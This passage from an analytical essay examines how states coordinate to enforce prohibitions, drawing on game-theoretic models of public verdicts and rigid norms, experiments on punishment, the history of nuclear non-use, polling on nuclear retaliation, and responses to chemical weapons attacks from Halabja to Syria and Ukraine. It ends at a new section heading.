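Hadfield and Weingast then add an institution that publicly classifies each act as a breach or not but has no power to punish anyone. If each buyer knows that the other consults the same institution, both can boycott when it announces a breach, and the seller behaves better because it expects a boycott. Unclear cases must be settled definitively, a requirement they call authoritative stewardship. Their example is the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland, which had no central force to carry out the law and so resembled the international system more closely than a modern state does.

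The same idea could work in the two-witness model, where a state uses its own estimate only as a clue to what the other state will do. A public verdict can be a much better clue. Suppose a treaty requires "adequate safeguards", and a panel announces that one country's safeguards are inadequate. Both states know that both have heard this. Even if each had privately thought the case borderline, neither now has to guess at the other's assessment. With a cutoff of 0.67, a state will join in punishing the breach if it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to act on the verdict. A trusted body could thus help states act together on a graded standard, as clarity helps them do with a prohibition. It could also help them enforce a flat ban when they disagree about the facts.

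In Hadfield and Weingast's account, enforcement depends on trust in the rulings. A buyer will join a costly boycott only if the rulings match its own idea of a breach often enough to be worth supporting, and this must be true of every buyer whose help is essential. If a treaty body keeps condemning a great power's friends, that power may stop enforcing the body's verdicts, even if the body formally treats every state equally. The other states may then be too weak to deter anyone.

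The rulings must also be predictable. A buyer boycotts today to deter later breaches, so it has to foresee how the institution will classify new cases, and expect the other buyer and the seller to foresee the same thing. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the system can tolerate much less uncertainty than any one buyer could. They think it will fail if the buyers' views differ too much, if the institution is erratic or open to bribes, or if the transactions are too complex to classify consistently. It can also fail if people do not know whether others will follow the new rulings or an older set of norms. A standard such as "adequate safeguards" could easily run into several of these problems, because states need to predict a panel's later verdicts as well as know its current one.

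A ruling also does little to prevent free riding, because a distant state may accept the ruling and still leave the punishment to the violator's neighbours.

### Rigid rules leave fewer excuses

A flat ban might also help by making a breach harder to excuse. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two roommates who share the cleaning. If each cleans when they judge that it is their turn, someone who is ill or overworked can skip a week, but a lazy roommate can also claim to be overworked. If they agree instead that Alice cleans on Sundays and Bob on Thursdays, missing a day clearly breaks the agreement, whatever the reason.

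In Lie-Panis and colleagues' model, people first choose whether to contribute to a common project, and strangers then decide whether to trust them. People differ in patience, measured by how much a future benefit is worth to them today, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contributing is usually a small burden, but hardship sometimes makes that burden greater than the benefit to everyone else. Strangers can see who failed to contribute, but they can't always tell a real hardship from a false one. In the model, *plausible deniability* is the chance that a false excuse succeeds.

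One model compares two norms. Under a flexible norm, strangers trust anyone who contributed or who appears to have faced hardship. Under a rigid norm, they trust only those who contributed. In the model's numerical example, a contribution normally costs 0.5, and a stranger's trust is worth 2. If a false excuse works 40% of the time, people contribute under the flexible norm only if their patience is at least 0.42. Under the rigid norm, excuses do not help, so a patience of 0.25 is enough. People with patience between 0.25 and 0.42 are opportunists, who contribute only when they have no excuse available.

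The rigid norm is more robust because it gets opportunists to contribute, but it is less efficient when people face hardship. In the same example, when someone contributes under hardship, the giver loses 2 and everyone else gains only 0.75 in total, a net loss of 1.25. Under the rigid norm, people whose patience is at least 0.67 contribute anyway to protect their reputation. People whose patience is between 0.5 and 0.67 refuse, and strangers stop trusting them, although they would have repaid that trust.

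When people are patient and false excuses rarely work, only the flexible norm lasts, because most people with an apparent excuse are trustworthy and strangers do better by forgiving them. As people become less patient and excuses easier to fake, only the rigid norm can support cooperation. If people are impatient enough, neither norm can. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect rigid rules among strangers and where trust is low, and flexible ones among family and friends.

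Rival governments are probably closer to strangers than to friends, and some of their excuses are very hard to check, such as the claim that anthrax was grown to test a vaccine. A ban on all such work would remove the excuse, but it would also stop real vaccine research. Even with a flat ban, if an ally breaks it for what looks like a good reason, other governments may decide that the ally is still trustworthy and leave the breach unpunished, which would make the ban flexible in practice.

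Better inspection could make a flexible rule safer. In the example, if false excuses never worked, the patience needed to contribute would be 0.25 under either norm, and the flexible norm would avoid the waste. A body that could reliably tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory would expose false excuses and give the other states a shared verdict.

The model describes how one observer judges one person, and Lie-Panis and colleagues explicitly set aside how enforcers coordinate. It therefore gives a reason for flat bans that is separate from coordination and would apply even to a single state enforcing a treaty alone. The result is still theoretical and has no new data behind it.

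### How people punish in experiments

Yoeli and colleagues tested whether people judge when to punish by category. They recruited 501 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and gave each of them five short stories. In one, a government responded to large protests by executing between one and ten peaceful protest leaders. Its partners in an economic and military alliance were deciding whether to impose sanctions. In a control version, the executions turned out to be an unsubstantiated rumour.

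Compared with the control, one execution raised support for a public denunciation by the alliance by 1.48 on the researchers' scale. Each further death raised it by only 0.01, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. People judged the government about as immoral for one execution as for ten. They also thought it more likely to kill again if its allies did nothing, and the number of deaths did not affect this expectation either.

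In another story, a country attacked an island that belonged to its neighbour. The island had no resources or strategic value, and its population varied between versions of the story from 1,000 to 10,000. Again the attack itself mattered most, raising support for defending the island by 1.06. Each additional thousand inhabitants raised support by another 0.04, a small but statistically significant effect. Over the whole range, that adds up to about a third of the effect of the attack, so people weren't completely indifferent to population.

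These results fit the theory, but the design may have made categories look stronger than they are. Each person read only one version of a story, and someone who reads about seven executions has no reason to think of seven as high or low. The range was also narrow, and a story with 10,000 executions might have produced a different answer. Every version with a death described a breach of the same flat rule against killing peaceful protesters. Nobody had to enforce a numerical limit or a graded standard, so the study can't show that people would have been less willing to enforce one.

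A further experiment involved 578 people and real money. One player chose which of two dice to roll. The fair die was equally likely to make the roller or a partner lose money, while the unfair die made the partner lose five times out of six. The partner's loss was either 25 or 50 cents, depending on the version. Some participants watched as outsiders and could spend up to 15 cents of their own money to punish the roller, who lost 3 cents for each cent spent. Others took the partner's place and said how much they would pay to leave the game before the roll.

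Unfairness made people more willing to pay both to punish and to leave the game. The size of the possible loss affected what they would pay to leave more than what they would pay to punish, and the difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.025; here *p* is the p-value, not the punishment cutoff). Yoeli and colleagues had predicted this because one person can decide alone to leave the game, whereas they think people's instincts about punishment developed in groups that had to coordinate.

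A more ordinary explanation is that outsiders had nothing of their own at stake in the roll, so its size mattered less to them. Anyone who cares about money will pay more to avoid losing 50 cents than to avoid losing 25. The experiment does suggest that some people will give up a little money to punish a wrong done to a stranger, which is necessary for a theory of collective response. But each punisher acted alone, and the punishment worked whatever anyone else did. To test the two-witness model directly, experimenters would have to give several punishers slightly different evidence, make sanctions fail unless enough of them joined, and compare a flat ban with a numerical limit.

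## What does the non-use of nuclear weapons show about enforcement?

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. This is about as clear a line as states have ever observed, because a nuclear explosion of any size in a war would break it. The record doesn't show whether states would enforce a clear prohibition, because in that time they have never had to decide whether to punish a breach.

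### How the line formed

Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), described how American officials came to treat nuclear weapons as different in kind from other weapons. This view was far from settled in the early years. When Chinese and North Korean forces threatened to defeat the Americans in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to beg President Truman not to use the bomb. Schelling did not recall Americans worrying much at the time about setting a precedent.

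John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, recognised the line and wanted to get rid of it. In February 1953 he told the National Security Council that it should break down "this false distinction", and in October he said the government had to remove the taboo somehow. A policy paper soon stated that nuclear weapons were "as available for use as other munitions". In 1955 Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. Schelling read such statements as exhortations. He thought governments could not abolish a tacit convention by declaring that it no longer existed, and that it might be harder to destroy than a written one because it existed in people's minds.

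President Johnson took the opposite view in September 1964, when he said, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." He noted that no nation had used one for nineteen dangerous years, and called any decision to do so "a political decision of the highest order". Schelling was struck by the nineteen years, which Johnson seemed to regard as an investment that a president would throw away by using even one small weapon. On this view, the line gets stronger each year that governments observe it.

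Defenders of the line also opposed weapons and projects that might blur it. The neutron bomb was a small nuclear weapon designed to kill with radiation while doing relatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents feared that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and that this would lead to the use of larger ones. They made this argument in the early 1960s and again under President Carter, whose administration did not put the weapon into production.

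Critics raised the same objection to peaceful nuclear explosions, which supporters wanted to use to dig harbours and divert rivers. The critics thought these would get the world used to nuclear explosions. Another proposal, from the 1970s, was to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. Schelling saw American arms controllers and energy analysts reject it unanimously without giving reasons, as if the objection were obvious.

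He also warned that someone who dislikes an all-or-none threshold can look for an occasion when crossing it would seem reasonable, to make later crossings easier. In 1954, Dulles and Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed using atomic bombs to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. The historian McGeorge Bundy suggests that they wanted to use the bombs partly to make nuclear use acceptable internationally.

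The Chinese threat to Taiwan and the nearby island of Quemoy in 1955 may have offered a better opportunity to use nuclear weapons. The United States could have fired short-range weapons at an invasion fleet, with no civilians nearby. Schelling thought that Eisenhower might have authorised this and that his European allies might have approved. China did not invade, so we don't know whether Schelling was right. If he was, other states might not have enforced even the clearest line in warfare against a state that chose its case well when it first crossed that line.

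### Why has nobody used them?

Political scientists disagree about why governments have not used nuclear weapons since 1945. Nina Tannenwald believes that they observe a *nuclear taboo*, an inhibition so strong that leaders regard using the weapons as unthinkable. Schwartz (2024), in *When Foreign Countries Push the Button*, summarises her argument that the taboo works through leaders' consciences, opinion at home and opinion abroad. Her evidence includes how officials talked about the weapons, and the American decision not to use them in Vietnam, where the Vietcong could not have retaliated in kind. Dulles is an awkward case for this theory because he clearly felt that a taboo existed, yet he repeatedly thought about nuclear use.

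T. V. Paul calls non-use a tradition, which is weaker than a taboo. In his account, leaders have held back largely because using nuclear weapons would damage their country's reputation. They might accept that damage if the stakes were high enough.

A third explanation is that leaders feared retaliation or had no military need for the weapons. Schelling thought the prospect of retaliation explained why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use them on each other. His more interesting cases were wars against countries without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without, as far as he knew, any public discussion of using nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. But a leader may hold back because there is no worthwhile target, or because other means work. In Korea, the landing at Inchon relieved the trapped American forces before Truman had to decide what to do if they faced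 destruction.

A leader whose conscience forbids nuclear use doesn't need other states to threaten punishment, and a leader who fears retaliation may be thinking only of the enemy. Reputation depends on third parties, but they can think badly of a country without imposing sanctions on it. So only some versions of the taboo and the tradition involve anything like a collective response.

Under the algebra of deterrence in the first section, non-use reveals little about that response. A nuclear explosion in a war would certainly be detected. Suppose that using a weapon would gain a government 1, and that a joint response would cancel the gain and inflict a loss of 100. The government would then hold back if it thought the chance of a response was more than about 1%. Outside observers therefore can't distinguish a government that expects almost certain punishment from one that sees a 2% risk.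 If using the weapon would gain the government nothing, it would hold back even if it expected no response.

Schelling asked whether the tradition of non-use could have recovered if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, or Nixon in Vietnam. Their use might have repeated the horror of Hiroshima and strengthened the inhibition, or it might have made the weapons seem useful, especially if the targets had been military. He said that we do not know. Discussing a possible "limited experiment" by India or Pakistan, he warned that there is "no history to tell us, or to tell them, what happens next".

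### What the surveys found

Since there are no recent cases, researchers have asked people about imaginary ones. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino had Americans read a mock news story in which an American nuclear strike on an al-Qaeda bomb laboratory in Syria killed 1,000 people. According to Schwartz, this study and a later one by two of the same researchers showed that most Americans would approve of a nuclear strike if it brought military advantages or saved American soldiers.

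The later study, Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), presented a hypothetical war in which the president faced a choice modelled on Truman's in 1945. He could continue a ground invasion of Iran, in which 20,000 Americans would die, or try to shock Iran into surrender by attacking the city of Mashhad. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that 67% of respondents preferred a conventional air strike that killed 100,000 civilians to the invasion. When the strike was nuclear and killed the same number, 55.6% preferred it. Support was about 11 percentage points lower for the nuclear strike, which suggests that respondents had some aversion to nuclear weapons but hardly treated their use as taboo.

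In another version of the scenario, the nuclear strike killed two million civilians. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, this was the only strike that respondents liked less than the invasion. Even so, Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60% would approve of it. Approval is a weaker test than preference, because people may back a president's decision that they would not have made themselves. But it may be more relevant to a government wondering whether the public would tolerate its use of the weapons.

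Critics think the survey scenarios favour nuclear use. According to Schwartz, Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery object that real governments have more than two options. Carpenter and Montgomery also found that support for nuclear use fell when the survey first reminded people of ethical norms. Other researchers reduced support by vividly describing civilian suffering. Lauren Sukin found that most Americans and South Koreans opposed using nuclear weapons first against Russia or North Korea, even after those countries had threatened to use theirs, though in her scenarios the enemy could retaliate.

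*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) used variations of the Iran scenario in experiments that began in 2019. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, because much depends on context and the individual.

Ordinary citizens do not decide on nuclear strikes, but they may influence those who do. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025) describes an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British officials in policy roles. Participants were noticeably more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons when they learned that the public strongly supported it.

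Most of these studies measure what people think about their own country using nuclear weapons, but how they would judge a foreign country that did so matters more for enforcement. Schwartz tested this on about 800 Americans in 2021. He adapted the story about the bomb laboratory so that Islamic State ran the laboratory, and varied which country attacked it. About 54% approved of the strike when the United States attacked, and practically the same share approved when France did. Approval fell to about 44% for Pakistan and 40% for Russia.

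Many American policymakers have assumed that allies would recoil from a country that used nuclear weapons. In 1950, NSC 68, a government paper, predicted that doubts would be greater in Western Europe than in the United States. Schwartz also expected people to judge an ally more harshly than their own country, and recorded this prediction before he saw the results, but he found no significant difference. In a further experiment, Americans were also less supportive of Russia when it used conventional weapons, so much of the gap seems to reflect dislike of Russia rather than a special objection to its nuclear weapons.

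A violator's friends and rivals could all see the same nuclear explosion and still disagree about whether to punish it, which is a problem for the idea that a clear breach produces a common judgment. In the two-witness model, a state that expects the violator's friends to excuse the attack would be less confident that they will join in punishing it. The Islamic State scenario probably exaggerates the difficulty, because few governments would want to punish a strike on a terrorist laboratory. The experiment also did not ask about refusing to impose sanctions after a strike, which is different from approving of the strike.

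### Russia's threats over Ukraine

The closest thing to a real test since 1945 began on 24 February 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine. President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces.

*The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes an almost universal pushback against Russia's nuclear threats. The United Nations General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to "deplore" the change in Russia's nuclear readiness. In June the members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons condemned all nuclear threats, whatever the circumstances. In the autumn, as its forces retreated, Russia announced that it was annexing the Ukrainian regions it held and promised to protect them by all available means. Foreign governments feared that it might use a nuclear weapon to keep them.

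The United States said it would respond but did not say publicly how. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, promised "catastrophic consequences" in September 2022 and said Washington had been more specific with Moscow in private. Officials had reasons to be vague. Monica Montgomery of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explained in October that American politicians had avoided talk of red lines since President Obama drew one over Syria. A red line can also seem to permit any brutality short of it. She added that some conceivable uses of nuclear weapons might not justify bringing NATO into the war.

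Her last point complicates the idea of a simple prohibition, because even when a rule is all-or-none, governments still have to choose how severely to punish a violation. An explosion over the Black Sea that killed nobody would break the tradition of non-use just as an attack on Kyiv would, but few people would want the same response to both. A violator could exploit this by choosing the mildest act that counts as nuclear use.

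Some Russians seem to regard a demonstration as less serious than a strike. The Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that about 72% of Russians rejected a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine, even in a scenario where holding back meant losing Crimea. But 36% supported a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports that Russian support for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries remained stable after the invasion, despite the Kremlin's rhetoric.

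China and India matter most for judging the collective response, because neither had joined the Western sanctions. In October 2022 India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. In November Xi Jinping told the German chancellor in Beijing that other countries should oppose the use of nuclear weapons or threats to use them. Later that month the G20, a group of the largest economies, declared at its Bali summit that "the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons is inadmissible".

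Governments that disagreed about the war could still agree in public about nuclear weapons. This fits Schelling's claim that an all-or-none line is easy for everyone to notice, and the statements presumably made each government more confident that the others objected too. But the statements required little sacrifice. Neither China nor India publicly committed to cutting trade with Russia if it used nuclear weapons, so the episode doesn't show whether either would have cut trade.

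The pushback did affect what Russia said. Podvig writes that its officials denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and pointed to their own doctrine, which allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression only "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy". Under this doctrine, Russia had to argue that losing the annexed regions would threaten its existence, even though hardly anyone recognised the annexation and Russia could end the danger by withdrawing its troops. In November 2024 Russia lowered the threshold to a "critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. Deciding whether Russia has met either condition requires judgment, as with any graded standard, unlike deciding whether it has used a nuclear weapon.

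Podvig concludes that the episode showed nuclear weapons to be essentially unusable. That seems too strong because, as he says himself, nobody outside Russia knows for certain whether its leaders seriously considered using them. If they did not, the pushback may have changed only their rhetoric. He does offer one hint that the pushback mattered to Russian hawks. Sergey Karaganov, who wants Russia to use a nuclear weapon against a NATO country, conceded in 2024 that Russia would first have to explain itself to the "World Majority", meaning the non-Western world.

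The threats also affected Ukraine's supporters. Andreas Umland and Mariana Budjeryn wrote in Nowa Europa Wschodnia in November 2026 that Ukraine keeps crossing the Kremlin's red lines, but Western fear of nuclear escalation limits military aid. The same fear could weaken the response to a nuclear attack. A country that confronts a nuclear power alone could lose a great deal, so its punishment cutoff would be high. A nuclear attack may therefore be one of the hardest breaches to punish, even though it is the easiest to recognise.

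By 2026 Russia's nuclear threats had lost some of their effect. In *Russia's grinding war in Ukraine shows the impotence of nuclear weapons*, Zhou (2026), a retired Chinese colonel, argued that the world's largest nuclear arsenal had not helped Russia on the battlefield. ForUA's *Ядерний шантаж РФ втрачає силу*, summarising a Financial Times report in October, says that Western countries now react less sharply to the threats, which recently included a promise to defend the Kaliningrad region with Russia's whole arsenal.

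Governments may have stopped protesting Russia's nuclear threats because they think it is bluffing, which would make the threats less useful to Russia. But they may also have grown used to language they once condemned, as the parents in Schelling's example get used to their child being in the water. The danger remains, and in August RBC-Ukraine's *Russian officials believe Putin could launch nuclear strike on Ukraine, media reports* said that some officials in Moscow were considering nuclear use as a last resort.

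### Would voters support a response?

Several polls have asked what governments should do after a nuclear attack, and the answers depend heavily on the victim. YouGov's *How should the West respond to Russia using nuclear weapons* asked Britons about a small weapon used on a military target and a weapon used on a city. The table shows what percentage wanted the West to respond with force.

| Target of the nuclear attack | Retaliate with nuclear weapons | Declare war without using them |
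|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian military | 7 | 21 |
| Ukrainian city | 7 | 26 |
| US military | 8 | 25 |
| US city | 14 | 25 |
| British military | 17 | 34 |
| British city | 27 | 31 |

Support for a military response rose by only 5 points when the target was a Ukrainian city instead of Ukrainian forces, although a city would presumably suffer far more deaths. This is consistent with people judging the kind of act more than the harm. But support for entering the war in some form rose by 25 points, from 33% to 58%, when the target was a British city instead of a Ukrainian one. The rule and the violation are equally clear in both cases, so clarity cannot explain the difference.

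Americans make a similar distinction. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Hesitant to Use Nuclear Weapons to Defend Allies*, 72% would support nuclear retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States, compared with 44% for an attack on a NATO ally. Europeans were even more reluctant in a survey described in The World's *Left unresolved part II* (2022). No more than 24% supported using nuclear weapons in any of four scenarios of conflict with Russia, including a response to a Russian nuclear strike on NATO troops.

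Economic punishment has much more public support than nuclear retaliation. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. They read a fictional report in which Ukraine fired missiles deep into Russia, and Russia then exploded three nuclear weapons over largely rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Fewer than one in five supported a nuclear strike on Russia, but 84% of the Britons and 78% of the Americans supported strict global sanctions, and more than half in each country did so strongly.

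Half of the participants had first seen graphics about nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun, and about the famine this could cause. About 18% of them supported nuclear retaliation, compared with 21% of the rest. Fear of escalation therefore seems to reduce support for the most dangerous response, though only slightly in this poll.

The large majorities for sanctions are the best evidence that voters would back a collective response. However, respondents could choose several options, so they could support sanctions without giving up any other option, and nobody told them how much prices might rise. The question also described sanctions "with China, India and the EU", although getting others to join is the hardest part of organising sanctions. Someone who supports an embargo that China and India have joined might be less willing to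 support one that those countries are undermining by buying Russian oil.

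## What happened when the ban on chemical weapons was broken?

Governments have broken the ban on chemical weapons several times since the 1980s, so unlike the rule against using nuclear weapons, it has a record of how other states responded to violations. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed the use of chemical weapons in war but did not provide for inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, strengthened the ban by also forbidding countries to make or keep them. Its 193 members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which checks that they comply.

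### Iraq in the 1980s

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iranian troops in the 1980–1988 war, and other governments knew it. In March 1986 specialists sent by the United Nations concluded that Iraqi forces were responsible. The president of the Security Council condemned Iraq in a statement, but the Council imposed no penalty.

On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian and Kurdish forces had just captured. Estimates of the dead range from 3,200 to 5,000. *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) describes how the United States prioritized its relations with Iraq and maintained that both Iran and Iraq had used gas, although there was no conclusive evidence that Iran had done so systematically. Three Security Council resolutions, one of them less than two months after Halabja, asked both sides to observe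 the Geneva Protocol but did not accuse Iraq directly. That September the US Senate voted for sanctions on Iraq, but the Reagan administration opposed the bill and it never became law.

The Protocol covered war between states, so a government could have questioned whether it protected Iraq's own Kurdish citizens, but not whether it protected Iranian soldiers. Governments that did not want to confront Iraq still made a fairly clear breach look like the fault of both sides.

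### Obama's red line

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama drew the best-known red line of recent times when he said his calculations would change if he saw "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". "A whole bunch" is a matter of degree, though people remember the statement as a flat ban. The following June, the White House announced that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people. It responded by giving the rebels more support.

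On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The US government estimated that about 1,400 people died, though some other estimates were much lower. President Obama prepared to strike, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked Parliament to support military action. The constitution did not require him to ask, as Orchard and Wiener (2023) point out in *Norms and Norm Contestation*. Parliament voted against him by 285 to 272.

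Obama then turned to Congress, where he was not assured of winning. A Pew poll at the time found that 29% of Americans favoured air strikes and 48% opposed them. Even the government that had drawn the line struggled to find the political will to enforce it, and losing its closest partner made that harder.

Russia, Syria's ally, offered an alternative to the use of force. In September the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed that Syria would join the Convention and surrender its weapons, and by June 2014 foreign ships had carried away the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared. Syria had stayed outside the Convention for twenty years and joined within a month of Ghouta, so the threat of force was probably a major reason it joined. But nobody punished the attack. Syria lost much of its arsenal, which is closer to what Iklé called a restorative measure than a punitive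 one.

Syria kept some of its chemical weapons. According to Newsday, it declared 26 sites, but the OPCW has reason to believe there were another 100. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and they found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets that Assad's government had hidden.

The Security Council had also committed itself, in a resolution of September 2013, to impose measures if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons again. Investigators later blamed the government for several chlorine attacks, and in February 2017 Western members proposed sanctions, which Russia and China vetoed. The 2013 commitment had no effect because carrying it out required another vote.

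### The missile strikes of 2017 and 2018

On 4 April 2017 Syrian aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States, now under President Trump, fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it believed the aircraft had used. In April 2018 a chlorine attack hit Douma, in eastern Ghouta, and within a week the United States, Britain and France struck three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme. The Security Council authorised neither operation.

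Other attacks drew no such response. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, by Fadel Abdulghany, head of the Syrian Network for Human Rights, describes the attacks on Al-Lataminah in March 2017, days before Khan Shaykhun. OPCW investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin there twice and dropped chlorine on a hospital. They published this in 2020, so foreign governments may not have been sure at the time, and proof that comes three years later does little to bring states together when they might act. These attacks also killed far fewer people and attracted much less publicity.

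Reports of chemical attacks became rare after the 2018 strikes. It is hard to attribute much of this decline to the strikes, because the government had by then recaptured the rebel areas around Damascus and had less need to use gas.

### Syria loses its vote

The OPCW's members responded more slowly. In 2018 they gave its investigators the power to name whoever was responsible for an attack in Syria, and the Al-Lataminah report was the first result. As Abdulghany explains, the executive council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind those attacks. Syria didn't comply, and in April 2021 the full membership suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office. Syria remained a member and could still attend meetings.

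No member had received this penalty before. According to Oman Observer's *Syria stripped of rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 87 countries voted for it, 15 voted against, including Russia, China and Iran, and 34 abstained. The other 57 members did not vote. The penalty cut off no trade and put no soldiers at risk, and Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls it largely symbolic, yet only 45% of the members voted for it.

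This result is fairly discouraging for the idea in Hadfield and Weingast's model that one public ruling can get punishers to act together. The investigators' verdict gave 87 governments something to agree on, but Syria and Russia rejected it, saying the West had politicised the organisation.

The OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. The suspension was originally to last until the director-general reported that Syria had completed every required measure, according to OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025). By late June 2026, Abdulghany writes, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still open. But the members had replaced the all-or-nothing condition with a graded one that let the council take account of progress. They did so for the sensible reason that a new government was cooperating. Syria's compliance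 improved because its regime fell, as in most of the successful cases Roberts found in 2001.

### Chlorine and tear gas

Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so a country caught with a stock of it has little defence. Chlorine, however, is widely used to purify water and make plastics. The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so a chlorine attack is as illegal as a sarin attack, but it is much easier to dispute. Syria could keep its chlorine after 2013, and the gas disperses quickly and leaves few distinctive traces, whereas chemists can still identify sarin's breakdown products weeks after an attack.

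Governments also seemed to regard the use of chlorine as a lesser offence. In 2015 Obama said that chlorine was not itself a listed chemical weapon, although using it as one could be prohibited. The United States did not bomb Syria over the chlorine attacks of 2014 and 2015. It sanctioned a number of Syrian officials after investigators blamed the Syrian government for some of the attacks.

The response was usually weaker when the gas was chlorine, but the chlorine attack on Douma drew the largest strike of the war. American officials suspected at the time that the attackers had also used sarin, though OPCW inspectors found no evidence of nerve agents. The attack also killed more people than most chlorine attacks and produced terrible pictures. A large enough death toll could therefore bring a strong response even when the gas was chlorine, so enforcement resembled a graded standard although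 the ban itself was absolute.

The line is even less obvious for riot-control agents such as CS, a form of tear gas. Under the Convention, police may use CS on a crowd, but an army may not use it as a method of warfare. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Ukraine has documented more than 14,000 cases of Russian forces using munitions with riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals since 2022. According to Western intelligence, Russian troops use the gas to force Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches and then shoot them. Most of the deaths then come from bullets, so a count of people killed by gas would miss the military purpose of using it.

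Ukraine's total comes from one side in the war, but laboratories approved by the OPCW have confirmed the tear gas CS in samples from the front. The first confirmation came in 2024, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). In November 2026 Ukraine presented a 79-page report on one case, a grenade that a drone had dropped into a trench in September 2024. The Russian envoy replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026).

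Some of the accusations involve a more dangerous chemical, chloropicrin, which armies used as a choking agent in the First World War and which is now mainly a pesticide. In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used it against Ukrainian troops. In July 2026 Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, reported Moscow's claim that Ukrainian forces had fired chloropicrin munitions twice that year.

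The response has been modest for a practice that has apparently gone on for more than four years. The United States, Britain and the EU have sanctioned Russian military units, officials and companies connected with chemical weapons. After the November report, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop and asked that the OPCW identify the perpetrators. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian prosecutors have named a Russian commander as a suspect.

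The type of gas may not be the main reason for this restraint. Russia has nuclear weapons, and Western governments had already imposed heavy sanctions on it over the invasion, so they had fewer penalties left to impose. If Russia had used sarin, they might have found a few more, but they probably would not have bombed Russian airbases.

### Deaths and responses

Governments paid more attention to chemical attacks in Syria than the number of deaths can explain. The United Nations human rights office estimated that the war killed about 307,000 civilians in its first ten years. Most counts of deaths from chemical weapons are below 2,000, less than 1% of that figure. More than 100,000 people had died before the Ghouta attack, and Obama had not threatened to attack Syria over any of the conventional killings.

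The 2018 battle for eastern Ghouta is better evidence that the category mattered than the earlier Ghouta attack, when the high death toll could also explain the response. From February, Syrian and Russian forces bombed and shelled the area, killing more than 1,000 civilians, and Western governments protested. Then chlorine killed between 40 and 50 people in Douma, and three of those governments launched missiles within a week. The place, the attacker and the Western leaders were the same, so the use of gas is the most obvious explanation for the stronger response.

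Harm does not explain the differences between chemical attacks very well either.

| Attack | Agent | Deaths (approx.) | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halabja, 1988 | Mustard and nerve agents | 3,200–5,000 | UN appeals to both sides |
| Ghouta, 2013 | Sarin | Up to 1,400 | Threat of force, removal of declared stockpile |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Sarin | 90 | American missile strike |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Novichok (nerve agent) | 1 | Expulsion of Russian diplomats by many countries |
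| Douma, 2018 | Chlorine | 40–50 | American, British and French missile strikes |

The attack that killed the most people drew the weakest response. In Salisbury, Russian agents used poison to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, but killed a local woman instead. Most of the governments that expelled diplomats were probably not reacting to the number of victims.

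### How sincere is public opposition?

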